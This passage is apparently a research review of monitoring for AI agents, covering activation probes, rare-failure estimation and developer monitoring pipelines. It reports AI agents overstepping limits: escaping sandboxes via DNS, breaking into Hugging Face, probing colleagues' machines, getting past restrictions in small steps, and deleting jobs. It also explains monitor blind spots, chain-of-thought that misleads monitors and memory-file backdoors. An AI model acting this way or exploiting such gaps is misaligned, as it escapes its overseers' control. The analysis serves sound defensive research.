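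*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with one that uses the model's activations. Each method tried to estimate how often random text would make a particular token the top choice of a transformer with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

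The importance sampling used gradients, which measure how changing each input token would affect the score of the target token. The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, estimates the probability from the activations of sampled inputs, without looking for an input that produces the target. The best version splits each sample's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different samples, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose an output needs an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs once in 10,000 samples. Each will appear six or seven times in the sample, but if the parts are independent, the two should occur together only once in 100 million inputs. Recombination produces about 43 such pairs among the 4.3 billion combinations, which matches that rate.

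Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two approaches, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles an input into a code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

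In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reused the same task and models. It found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero, because it found no input that produced them. Recombining activations avoided this but tended to overestimate the probability, because uncorrelated parts of an activation may still depend on each other.

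Parulekar and Liu's own method, *multilevel splitting*, breaks a very rare event into a series of less rare ones. It starts with ordinary activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, creates variations of them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If 10% pass at each of six levels, the estimate is one in a million. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the other. Recombination did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

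The experiments cover only very small models and single-token outputs. Splitting uses a smooth distribution fitted to the recorded activations, so it may reach activations that no text can produce. Parulekar and Liu describe the results as diagnostic evidence and explicitly not as a way to certify that a model is safe.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Harmful answers from larger models can also be rare because a model chooses each word partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

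To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made a deliberately unsafe version of each model. They used the difference-of-means method to find a direction for harmfulness, then used that direction to push the model towards harmful answers. They sampled from this version and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

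The unsafe version must be able to produce every answer the original can. Mixing in some of the original model's own word choices ensures this. But a possible answer may still not appear in 500 samples. If the original has a harmful tendency that the added direction does not encourage, the estimate will probably be too low.

Small changes in wording had a large effect on the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of nearly every question, without trying to get around the safety training. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for one of the rewordings. We therefore can't infer much about similar prompts from a precise estimate for one prompt.

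The researchers also used 30% of the reworded questions to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. This test is easier than deployment because a random split leaves versions of most questions in both groups. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

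### Tail estimates for commercial models

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*) use multilevel splitting without access to a model's internals. They point out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviours occur in realistic conversations, loses resolution when the behaviours are rare enough. Their method, RareTrap, replaces the yes-or-no result with a measure of severity. In one set of tests, they measured severity by the length of the answer and set a target of at least 20,000 tokens.

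RareTrap generates random strings of tokens as prompts, keeps the 10% that produce the longest answers, searches for more prompts whose answers are at least that long, and repeats. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cutoff for the top 10% rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. About a third of the last group reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated chance of a random prompt producing an answer that long was $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or roughly one in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of purely random prompts would have produced about one such answer on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced answers that long for 1.3% of prompts.

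In four comparisons, the average estimates closely matched those from ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered.

The estimates don't measure how often the behaviour would occur in real use. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, which suggests that they bore little resemblance to ordinary requests. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues treat this as a change in what they are measuring, because each probability depends on both the model and the source of the prompts.

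### A switch that is fully off

Answer length suits this method because an answer of 8,000 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000. A trigger may offer no such steps. Consider again the coding assistant that writes insecure code whenever a request names one discontinued database library, which happens once in ten million requests. Suppose its other requests follow the curve in the earlier example, where the riskiest of ten million queries had one chance in 800,000 of causing the behaviour. The share of requests with an elicitation probability above $q$ is then

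$$S(q) = S_{\text{smooth}}(q) + 10^{-7}$$

for any $q$ below 1. In a sample of 1,000, the smooth part is at least about one in 1,000 wherever there are data, so the trigger changes the curve by at most one part in 10,000. Only one sample in 10,000 would contain the trigger. In all the others, the ten highest values are the same as they would be without the flaw, and so is the forecast. At ten million requests a day, the developer would expect almost no failures but get about one a day.

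Measuring the same sample more precisely cannot solve this. The toy network's silent unit, for instance, gave exactly zero on every sampled input, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Sampling from an unsafe version of the model, as Angell and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because it estimates how often a given prompt leads to a rare answer. With this trigger, the prompt itself is rare and almost always produces the answer.

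Recombining activations looks more promising when a trigger has several parts, like the sleeper agents' combination of year and topic. But Wu and Hilton recombine activations just before the output. If an earlier layer detects the combination, it has already run on each prompt separately without detecting it. Someone would have to recombine activations before that layer and then run the rest of the model on the result.

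Methods that search for new inputs can in principle reach the trigger, but they need some sign that they are getting closer. The coding assistant provides no such sign if it handles every other library normally. If inputs close to the trigger shift the activations, as they did in most of the backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, a search could follow those shifts.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for a model that behaves well only during training. Testers would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. They would have to define "catastrophic" strictly enough that the model could not meet the definition by accident. The probability they need to estimate could be extremely small. For example, if a trigger consists of six particular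 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, six random tokens will match it with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-29}$. The smallest probability in Wu and Hilton's experiments was $10^{-9}$.

A method that calculates probabilities from the weights would not need the trigger to appear in a sample. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports such a method for simple networks with random weights. The method calculates statistics of the activations layer by layer, then uses them to estimate how often an output exceeds a threshold. When that probability was below one divided by the number of samples, it was more accurate than any of the sampling methods in the comparison. Ordinary sampling was even less accurate than always answering zero, presumably because a single sample above the threshold makes its estimate far too high. However, these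 networks were untrained, so they contained no learned triggers, and nobody has shown that the method would reveal one in a trained language model.

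## Whether danger spread over many steps or sessions shows in any one reading

Methods for estimating rare failures mostly treat a failure as the result of one prompt, seen in one answer. An agent that works alone for days may do harm over thousands of steps. A monitor that reads one moment at a time can miss this harm because a long input can dilute a brief signal, or because each step of a harmful plan can be harmless by itself. The danger can also depend on something outside the network, such as a memory file that the agent carries from one session to the next, a new tool, or a later round of training.

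### A brief signal in a long input

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes a few high scores. If 20 tokens in a transcript of 100,000 score 10 points above the baseline, they raise the mean by only 0.002 points, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary differences between transcripts.

Taking the highest score instead keeps all 10 points, but every token then becomes another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, the chance that a harmless transcript of 100,000 tokens raises an alarm is

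$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

At 900,000 tokens, the chance of a false alarm is about 59%. To reduce that chance to 1% for the shorter transcript, developers would need a threshold that only one harmless token in ten million exceeds. The calculation treats tokens as independent, but neighbouring tokens tend to score alike, so the false alarms would probably be concentrated in fewer transcripts.

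An *attention probe* learns which tokens to count. It gives each token a score $v_j$ and an importance $a_j$, and computes a weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

If the 20 incriminating tokens have an importance 5 higher than the rest, each gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a 200-token prompt, they get 94% of the total weight and raise the score by 9.4 points. In a 100,000-token transcript, they get 2.9% and raise it by only 0.29. Training on short prompts does little to increase the difference in importance beyond 5, because 5 is already enough for prompts of that length.

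Kramár and colleagues measured these effects in their January 2026 study of probes for Gemini. They embedded complete requests for cyberattack help in large amounts of code, and compared them with harmless coding prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. Every probe in the table except the last was trained only on short prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
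|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 scoring rules | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A threshold set on short prompts can fit long ones badly, as the probe that flagged 82.1% of harmless prompts shows. If harmless scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 scores would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. With 20 scoring rules, going from 1,000 scores to a million per rule would raise the sum of the highest scores by roughly 32 standard deviations, even without an attack.

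The ten-token window avoids both errors. Twenty suspicious tokens in a row fill the window and raise its average by the full 10 points, while a single stray token raises it by only 1. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also produced rules based on the highest scores.

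The test favors such rules because each attack was confined to one part of the transcript. If the 20 suspicious tokens were spread evenly through the transcript, no window would contain more than one of them, and the highest window average would rise by about 1 point instead of 10.

Monitors that read text also miss brief signals. Anthropic tested a Claude model that reviews transcripts on 20 hard cases, three times each. It caught 87% when the cases appeared on their own, 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came before them, and 32% when another 200,000 came after. Anthropic considers the last arrangement less like real use, where the monitor runs many times during one transcript. On a broader set of cases, it caught 87% whether 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens came first.

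### Harmless steps towards a harmful result

Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations that begin with innocent or ambiguous questions about cybersecurity and become openly malicious over several turns. The ten-token window missed 26% of these and flagged 11% of harmless conversations written to resemble them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the same text, missed 14% and flagged 20%. The probe's training data contained only 41 such attacks, so more examples might help. These conversations end in an explicit request, though, and a plan carefully divided into steps might never contain one.

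OpenAI encountered this problem with the long-running model whose internal use it paused. OpenAI explains that the model spent an hour getting past a restriction to try to submit benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It had been told to post them only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for GitHub. In another case, the model got past a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone.

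OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that reviews the agent's whole trajectory so far. In the company's words, the question for such a monitor is "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. In one miss, the model explored other machines under its user's account and tried to enter some belonging to colleagues, without good reason. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier actions when replayed. The test is evidence of improvement on known failures but provides little information about unfamiliar ones.

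OpenAI's post describes a monitor of actions, not activations. A probe could in principle follow a sequence too, by adding up weak evidence. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the reading at each step is twice as likely under the harmful plan as in ordinary work. The highest single reading never gives a factor of more than 2. If the readings are independent, together they give a factor of

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

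Even so, if one run in a million is harmful, a run with all ten readings has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful.

Adding up scores doesn't help when the danger lies entirely in the combination. Suppose an office agent copies a client list into a folder and later makes the folder public. One activation, $z_1$, is 1 when the agent copies client data and otherwise 0, and another, $z_2$, does the same when it makes a folder public. The probe's score is

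$$s = z_1 + z_2 - 1.5$$

The score is −0.5 at each step, so a monitor that flags scores above 0 raises no alarm. If the monitor instead takes the highest value of each activation over the whole run and then computes the score, it gets 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and raises an alarm. But it would also raise a false alarm when the agent copies client data into one folder and publishes a different folder, which is likely to happen eventually in a long run.

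A single reading can still be enough if the network itself connects the steps. Attention can carry information about the copied list forward to when the agent publishes the folder. If the model then computes that it is about to expose the clients, a probe can detect this without any record of earlier scores. An agent that deliberately follows a plan presumably makes such a connection at least when it chooses the next step.

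Harm can also build up without a plan. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. A model that has forgotten the instruction to post only to Slack may not represent posting elsewhere as wrong. A probe for harmful intent would then have nothing to detect, but a monitor given the original instruction and the list of actions could detect the conflict.

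### Following a probe's score over time

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied how a probe's score changes while a model reasons, in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*. They used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. They aimed to use the activations during the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful.

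Reading only the last token worked poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.720. The estimated probability of harm changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so the result depended heavily on which token was read. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.913. Taking the maximum of each internal value across tokens before computing the score, as in the client-list example, gave 0.925. This method can combine signals from different tokens.

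The researchers then computed the score at each token, using everything up to that point. They summarised the resulting curve by features such as its average, trend, fluctuation and where it settled, and trained a second classifier to predict harm from these features. In the 34 comparisons where the ordinary probe's AUROC was below 0.70, the second classifier raised it by an average of 0.217. It added little where the probe already worked well.

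Part of this gain may come from correcting a probe that points the wrong way. On one test set, the ordinary probe for a Gemma model scored 0.307, so reversing it would have given 0.693. A curve classifier trained on labelled examples from the same source reached 0.933, which suggests that the curve also held other information. Developers can make this kind of correction only if they have labelled examples or another domain similar enough to learn from.

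For harmful answers, the most useful features described where the curve settled, and accuracy improved as the classifier was given more of the reasoning. For mistakes in mathematics, fluctuations mattered more, and about 5% of the reasoning was enough for nearly the best result. So there may be no single pattern over time that signals every kind of trouble.

The method did less well on the cases that most need an internal monitor, where the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, or the reverse. At a 5% false-positive rate, both the ordinary probe and the curve classifier caught roughly 40% of the harmful cases. The classifier was ahead in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small to establish a difference. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested the method only within single answers. A plan carried out over days of tool use would produce a far longer curve,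 with many harmless rises and falls.

### A danger that needs a memory file

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes a model organism whose dangerous behaviour depended on earlier sessions. Researchers trained it to put bugs and other flaws into code, but only after it had worked in several separate contexts with the same external memory file. They chose a behaviour that audits would find hard to detect, but did not train the model to disguise it or to avoid mentioning it in unfamiliar situations.

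Anthropic then audited the model with the methods it uses in practice and missed the flaw. Its audits had detected the misaligned models in every previous exercise of this kind, although in one of them an automated auditor working alone found the planted behaviour only seven times out of ten. Anthropic states that its monitoring does detect the memory-dependent behaviour, and that its tools for checking reinforcement learning data flag the data used to train the model.

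The audit's failure fits a gap in input coverage. Let $x_k$ be the user's request in session $k$ and $m_k$ the memory file at the start of it. The activations and the next version of the file are then

$$h_k = F(x_k, m_k), \qquad m_{k+1} = G(x_k, m_k)$$

where $F$ and $G$ describe what the agent computes and writes. A suite that starts every test with an empty file $m_0$ examines only $F(x, m_0)$, however many requests it includes. Covering the possible histories is far more work. With ten kinds of session and a behaviour that appears after five, there are already $10^5$, or 100,000, sequences to try.

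The exercise supports live monitoring, but it doesn't show that probes would have caught the flaw. Anthropic mainly monitors with Claude models that read the text of prompts and answers. The company gives no detection rate for this organism and reports no test of activation probes on it. The monitors may also have had an easier task than they would with a model trained to hide what it was doing.

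A live probe would at least have had the right inputs. When an agent opens its memory file, the contents enter the prompt and influence the activations, so the structure is active while the probe is running. If the weights stay the same, nothing else inside the network carries over from one session to the next. Copies of a model also have to pass complex plans to each other through files, code or messages, so Anthropic expects monitors or employees to notice the plans spreading. A session that exceeds the model's context limit also relies on text to carry information forward, because the software replaces earlier text with a summary.

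However, a note can preserve an instruction without recording the motive behind it. Suppose a coding agent with a bad aim writes in the file, "Skip the input check in the payments module; it slows the tests." Two sessions later, the agent reads the note and follows it in good faith. A probe for harmful intent might activate in the first session, when the agent writes the note, but not in the third, when the flaw enters the code. A monitor that examines only the third session would miss the connection. Developers could store the probe's score with each note, so that notes with suspicious scores get more scrutiny in later sessions.

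Some dangers don't appear in the activations because they depend on facts the network has no information about. If an administrator redirects a clean-up command from temporary files to live customer records and nobody tells the agent, the same request produces the same activations before and after the change. An internal monitor therefore can't distinguish the harmful case from the safe one before the agent runs the command.

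### How quickly probes go stale

Further training of a model can make an old probe unreliable, even for dangers it once detected well. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then retested them unchanged after twelve kinds of model update. The study covered 2,520 cases across different models, updates, layers, properties and training samples.

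Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. Finetuning with a small set of added weights did so in 43% to 54% of cases. After finetuning, AUROC was below 0.70 in about 14% of cases, which Duan considered unusable.

Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. AUROC understates the practical loss. For the probe that detects high-stakes conversations, the median loss was 0.014 in AUROC but about 12 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

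A rotation of the relevant direction can produce this pattern. Suppose the average scores of dangerous and harmless inputs lie 4 standard deviations apart, both groups follow a bell curve, and an update turns the direction between them by 35°. The old probe measures only the part that still lies along its own direction:

$$4 \cos 35^\circ \approx 3.3$$

AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.990, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls from about 95% to 83%, even if the developers reset the threshold for the updated model.

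In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured such rotations in four families of open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He trained probes for unsafe requests on each base model and applied them unchanged to two models derived from it, a chat model and one trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction between safe and unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the original prompts and 0.053 on a new set. Most of the larger changes were improvements.

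This seems to contradict Duan's results, but Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, the same collection of prompts used for Duan's most stable probe. The distinction between safe and unsafe requests may survive training better than other distinctions do. Part of what survives is rather crude, since Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

Even XSTest probes can perform worse after the model they monitor changes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a drop of 8.1 points in a 7-billion-parameter model after finetuning on 256 examples related to refusal. The paper's alternative describes each activation by its similarity to the activations of fixed reference inputs, which kept the average drop below 5 points in a smaller model.

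Probes may lose accuracy much faster while a model is still in training. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model during training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. By contrast, *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a probe, fitted after 400,000 steps of pretraining, that still had an AUROC of 0.74 on the final model, after more than 2.6 million steps. That probe predicted success on ordinary tasks rather than danger, so the comparison mainly shows that the number of training steps is a poor guide to how long a probe stays accurate.

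These results don't support a fixed schedule for refitting. Duan recommends checking probes after any finetuning, starting with those that seem most likely to fail. If his 43% rate held, a company that finetunes its model every month and runs four probes could expect about 20 large drops a year.

Repair may be fairly easy for known dangers. Duan tried *realignment*, which corrects for the shift in activations using inputs not labelled as dangerous or harmless, on 111 stale cases, and it repaired all of them. New probes trained on the updated activations also recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information had usually moved rather than disappeared.

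Realignment is harder for dormant structures because it relies on inputs that activate the directions it needs to correct. If a unit is inactive on all of those inputs, they can't show how its effect has changed. Checking the probe on old examples also won't uncover new dangers, such as the support assistant's unapproved refunds.

Adding a tool or a memory file changes the range of inputs but not the model's weights, so the direction a probe reads need not change. Duan's experiments don't cover this situation, but Kramár and colleagues give indirect evidence that a change in inputs can matter a lot. The same probe flagged about 1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of very long ones. A tool that loads whole code repositories into the prompt could have a similar effect as soon as it is added. Developers can measure the new false-positive rate on a sample of harmless traffic, but to measure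 recall they need dangerous examples that involve the new tool, and at first they may have none.

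## How much live monitoring closes the gap

A dormant structure has to become active before it can do harm in deployment, so a monitor that reads all live activity also runs on the triggering input, even if no test included it. Whether the monitor prevents the harm depends on how much activity the developer monitors, which detectors it uses, and how quickly someone acts on an alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described how they monitor the agents they use internally, but they have published few figures on how well this works.

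### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The early layers use little compute and examine a lot of activity, while the later ones use much more compute on the few cases that reach them.

OpenAI first runs activation probes, which it tunes for high recall despite the false alarms because most activity they don't flag gets no further review. A language model then reviews the flagged cases. Diario TI reports that this reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. If something looks suspicious, an investigating agent reads the monitored agent's full history and can run code in a sealed environment. One kind of investigator looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour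 worth studying. For sensitive work, a final automated check compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before it alerts a person.

The reviewer also receives the random 5% of unflagged traffic, because the probes' alarms can't reveal what the probes miss. OpenAI doesn't apply the probes to frontier reinforcement learning runs or to employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean they would flag too much of this traffic to save the reviewer any work. The reviewer checks these agents whenever they finish a turn or condense their earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

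For models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tools. Its monitoring of customers' use is more limited, covering some tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. This monitoring can pause a conversation, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. An office agent that copies confidential files only on a live system would probably do so at a customer's company, where monitoring is more limited.

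### From alarm to stop

High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. With checks every 30 minutes, an agent that did something harmful just after one check could continue for about 45 minutes before anyone was alerted.

The delay can be much longer outside frontier training, the only work where an alert can wake someone at night. According to Diario TI, false alarms keep OpenAI from using night alerts for other work. Alerts on most other traffic go out only in working hours, and OpenAI has turned them off for internal Codex use. If working hours end at six on Friday and start at nine on Monday, an alert could wait 63 hours. Some critical alerts pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause it if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

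Stopping the model is the fast part. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November for its research infrastructure. Every request for model output there carries a job number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission to continue. After a monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests.

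### The July and September escapes

OpenAI later tested its expanded monitoring on the Hugging Face incident, which had begun in evaluations without misalignment monitors. It replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the current monitors switched on. OpenAI says the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The company believes this would have left enough time to intervene. Diario TI points out that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the result.

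The replay is weak evidence about new dangers, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response to this incident. The 30-hour margin is also specific to this attack. An agent that wiped a database one minute after escaping would have finished 29 minutes before the alert.

The September escape is better evidence because it happened live. During a training run, a model used DNS queries, the requests that look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI gives 15 minutes for the alert, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Even if that person had ordered a stop at once and Control Room had already existed, the model could have kept working for about 19 minutes, enough for about 110 actions at one every ten seconds.

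Neither case provides much evidence about activation probes. Frontier training runs don't use the probes, so if this was already true in September, the language-model reviewer caught the escape without them. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but the October post gives no detection rates for any layer.

Gaps in coverage can also be hard for the people running a monitoring system to see. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research tested the system as it was before the expansion and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

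### What random review can find

If a dangerous event doesn't activate the probes, it has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer through the random sample. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the dangerous events it sees, the chance of a catch falls to 4%. With a chance $q$ for each event and $n$ independent events, the chance of at least one catch is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

This reaches 95% at $n = 59$ when $q$ is 5% and at $n = 74$ when $q$ is 4%. How long that takes depends on how often the failure occurs.

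| Frequency of the missed failure | Time to a 95% chance of a catch, perfect reviewer | Same, reviewer with 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 6 days | 1 week |
| 1 a day | 2 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 a month | 5 years | 6 years |

If random review has a 4% chance of catching each event, an average of 24 events get past before the first catch. Random review is useful against a failure that recurs often and does limited damage each time, such as the support assistant's unapproved refunds. But a single decisive act has a 95% or 96% chance of getting through.

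The calculation also assumes that the events are spread out in time. If 10,000 copies of a maintenance agent all misbehave on the night of a software update, the sample will include about 500 of them and the reviewer will almost certainly notice, but all 10,000 may have finished by then.

For a danger that builds up over many steps, the chance of review depends on whether the developer samples whole runs or individual turns. Suppose that signs of a harmful plan appear in 20 turns of one run. If the developer samples 5% of runs, the chance that it reviews this one is 5%. If it independently samples 5% of turns, the chance that it reviews at least one of the 20 is 64%, although a reviewer who sees a single turn may not recognise the plan.

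Reviewers can also use the sample to estimate the probes' recall. Suppose reviewers with 80% recall find two dangerous events in a month's random sample. The probes then missed about $2/0.04 = 50$ that month. If the same reviewers confirm 120 of the events that the probes flagged, the probes caught about 150 dangerous events, and their recall on real traffic is about 150 out of 200, or 75%. A fixed suite can't produce this estimate because it contains only dangers that somebody chose to include. Even if the reviewers find nothing in the sample, the probes could still have missed more than 70 events.

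A developer can get more from the same amount of review by focusing it where the possible harm is greatest. Suppose 4% of agent runs have access that lets them delete important data. A developer with the capacity to review 5% of all runs could review all of those and still sample about one in 100 of the others. Any run in which that access triggered a failure would then be reviewed. OpenAI does something similar by sending all frontier training traffic to the reviewer.

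Reading everything closely would cost far more. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR investigated the Hugging Face incident by using AI models to read about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on the work, or about $300 a transcript. A routine review is much shallower, so it costs less and presumably misses more.

### Anthropic's offline monitoring

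Anthropic monitors its agents mostly by having Claude models read transcripts of the agents' work afterwards, which is called *offline monitoring*. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems with a probe as the first stage, but these guard against users who try to get harmful help from a model.

In April, Anthropic's monitors covered most of the traffic from its most common agent software, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. At that rate, even a monitor that recognises every failure it samples would need about 1,500 independent failures to have a 95% chance of catching one. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into real organisations were in traffic sampled at 0.2%. The chance of sampling any of the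 three break-ins would have been 0.6% if each had counted as a single item, but it was probably higher because each involved many steps. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

A flagged case can also fail to reach a person. As of April, a second stage discarded 95% of what the main monitor flagged, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, the sort of destructive action that live monitoring should stop. The first stage flagged both incidents, but the second passed neither on to researchers, probably because Anthropic had tuned it to detect the most serious kinds of sabotage.

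Human review can be slow as well. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and the company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. METR's October review of Anthropic's monitoring found that people were reading flagged cases days late. OpenAI also reviews activity after the fact, but tries to raise an alert within minutes.

### What the published figures leave out

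GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, concludes that outsiders can't judge either company's system from what the company has disclosed. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. Synthetic attacks are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do.

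In a small test described in Anthropic's April report, the current monitor flagged all five transcripts from an internal exercise. When Anthropic mixed the five into a day of ordinary traffic, the second stage forwarded four. The first result alone would suggest a detection rate of 100%. Even the second result is very uncertain, because four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%.

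OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. A random sample of unflagged traffic avoids that bias, so OpenAI could learn more from its 5% sample than from its employees' reports, and could publish the result.

GovAI wants companies to report what fraction of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, how many synthetic attacks reach a person and get escalated, and how long detection takes. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) similarly proposes that independent evaluators working inside a company should test claims about coverage and detection ability separately. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning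 run, which may provide such evidence.

These figures would still be better evidence about familiar dangers than about unfamiliar ones. Somebody has to imagine a synthetic attack to write it, so a collection of them is itself a fixed suite. A monitor that catches 95% of the attacks in the collection could have any detection rate on attacks with a structure that nobody imagined.

### When written reasoning reveals less

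Apart from OpenAI's probes, the monitors in both companies mostly read text. Much of their evidence comes from the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes that intention down.

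Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring. OpenAI says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Diario TI cites a METR finding that, in an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. The model's justification for its actions apparently made the monitor less likely to flag them.

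A monitor can detect an agent's actions, such as deleting backups, even when the agent's reasoning reveals little about why it is taking them. But actions are poor evidence when the harm depends on the motive, as when a model deliberately does mediocre work on a safety project, and they give no warning before the first harmful step. Activations can help in both cases. The network has to compute a decision whether or not it writes it down, so a probe may find evidence that is missing from the text. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

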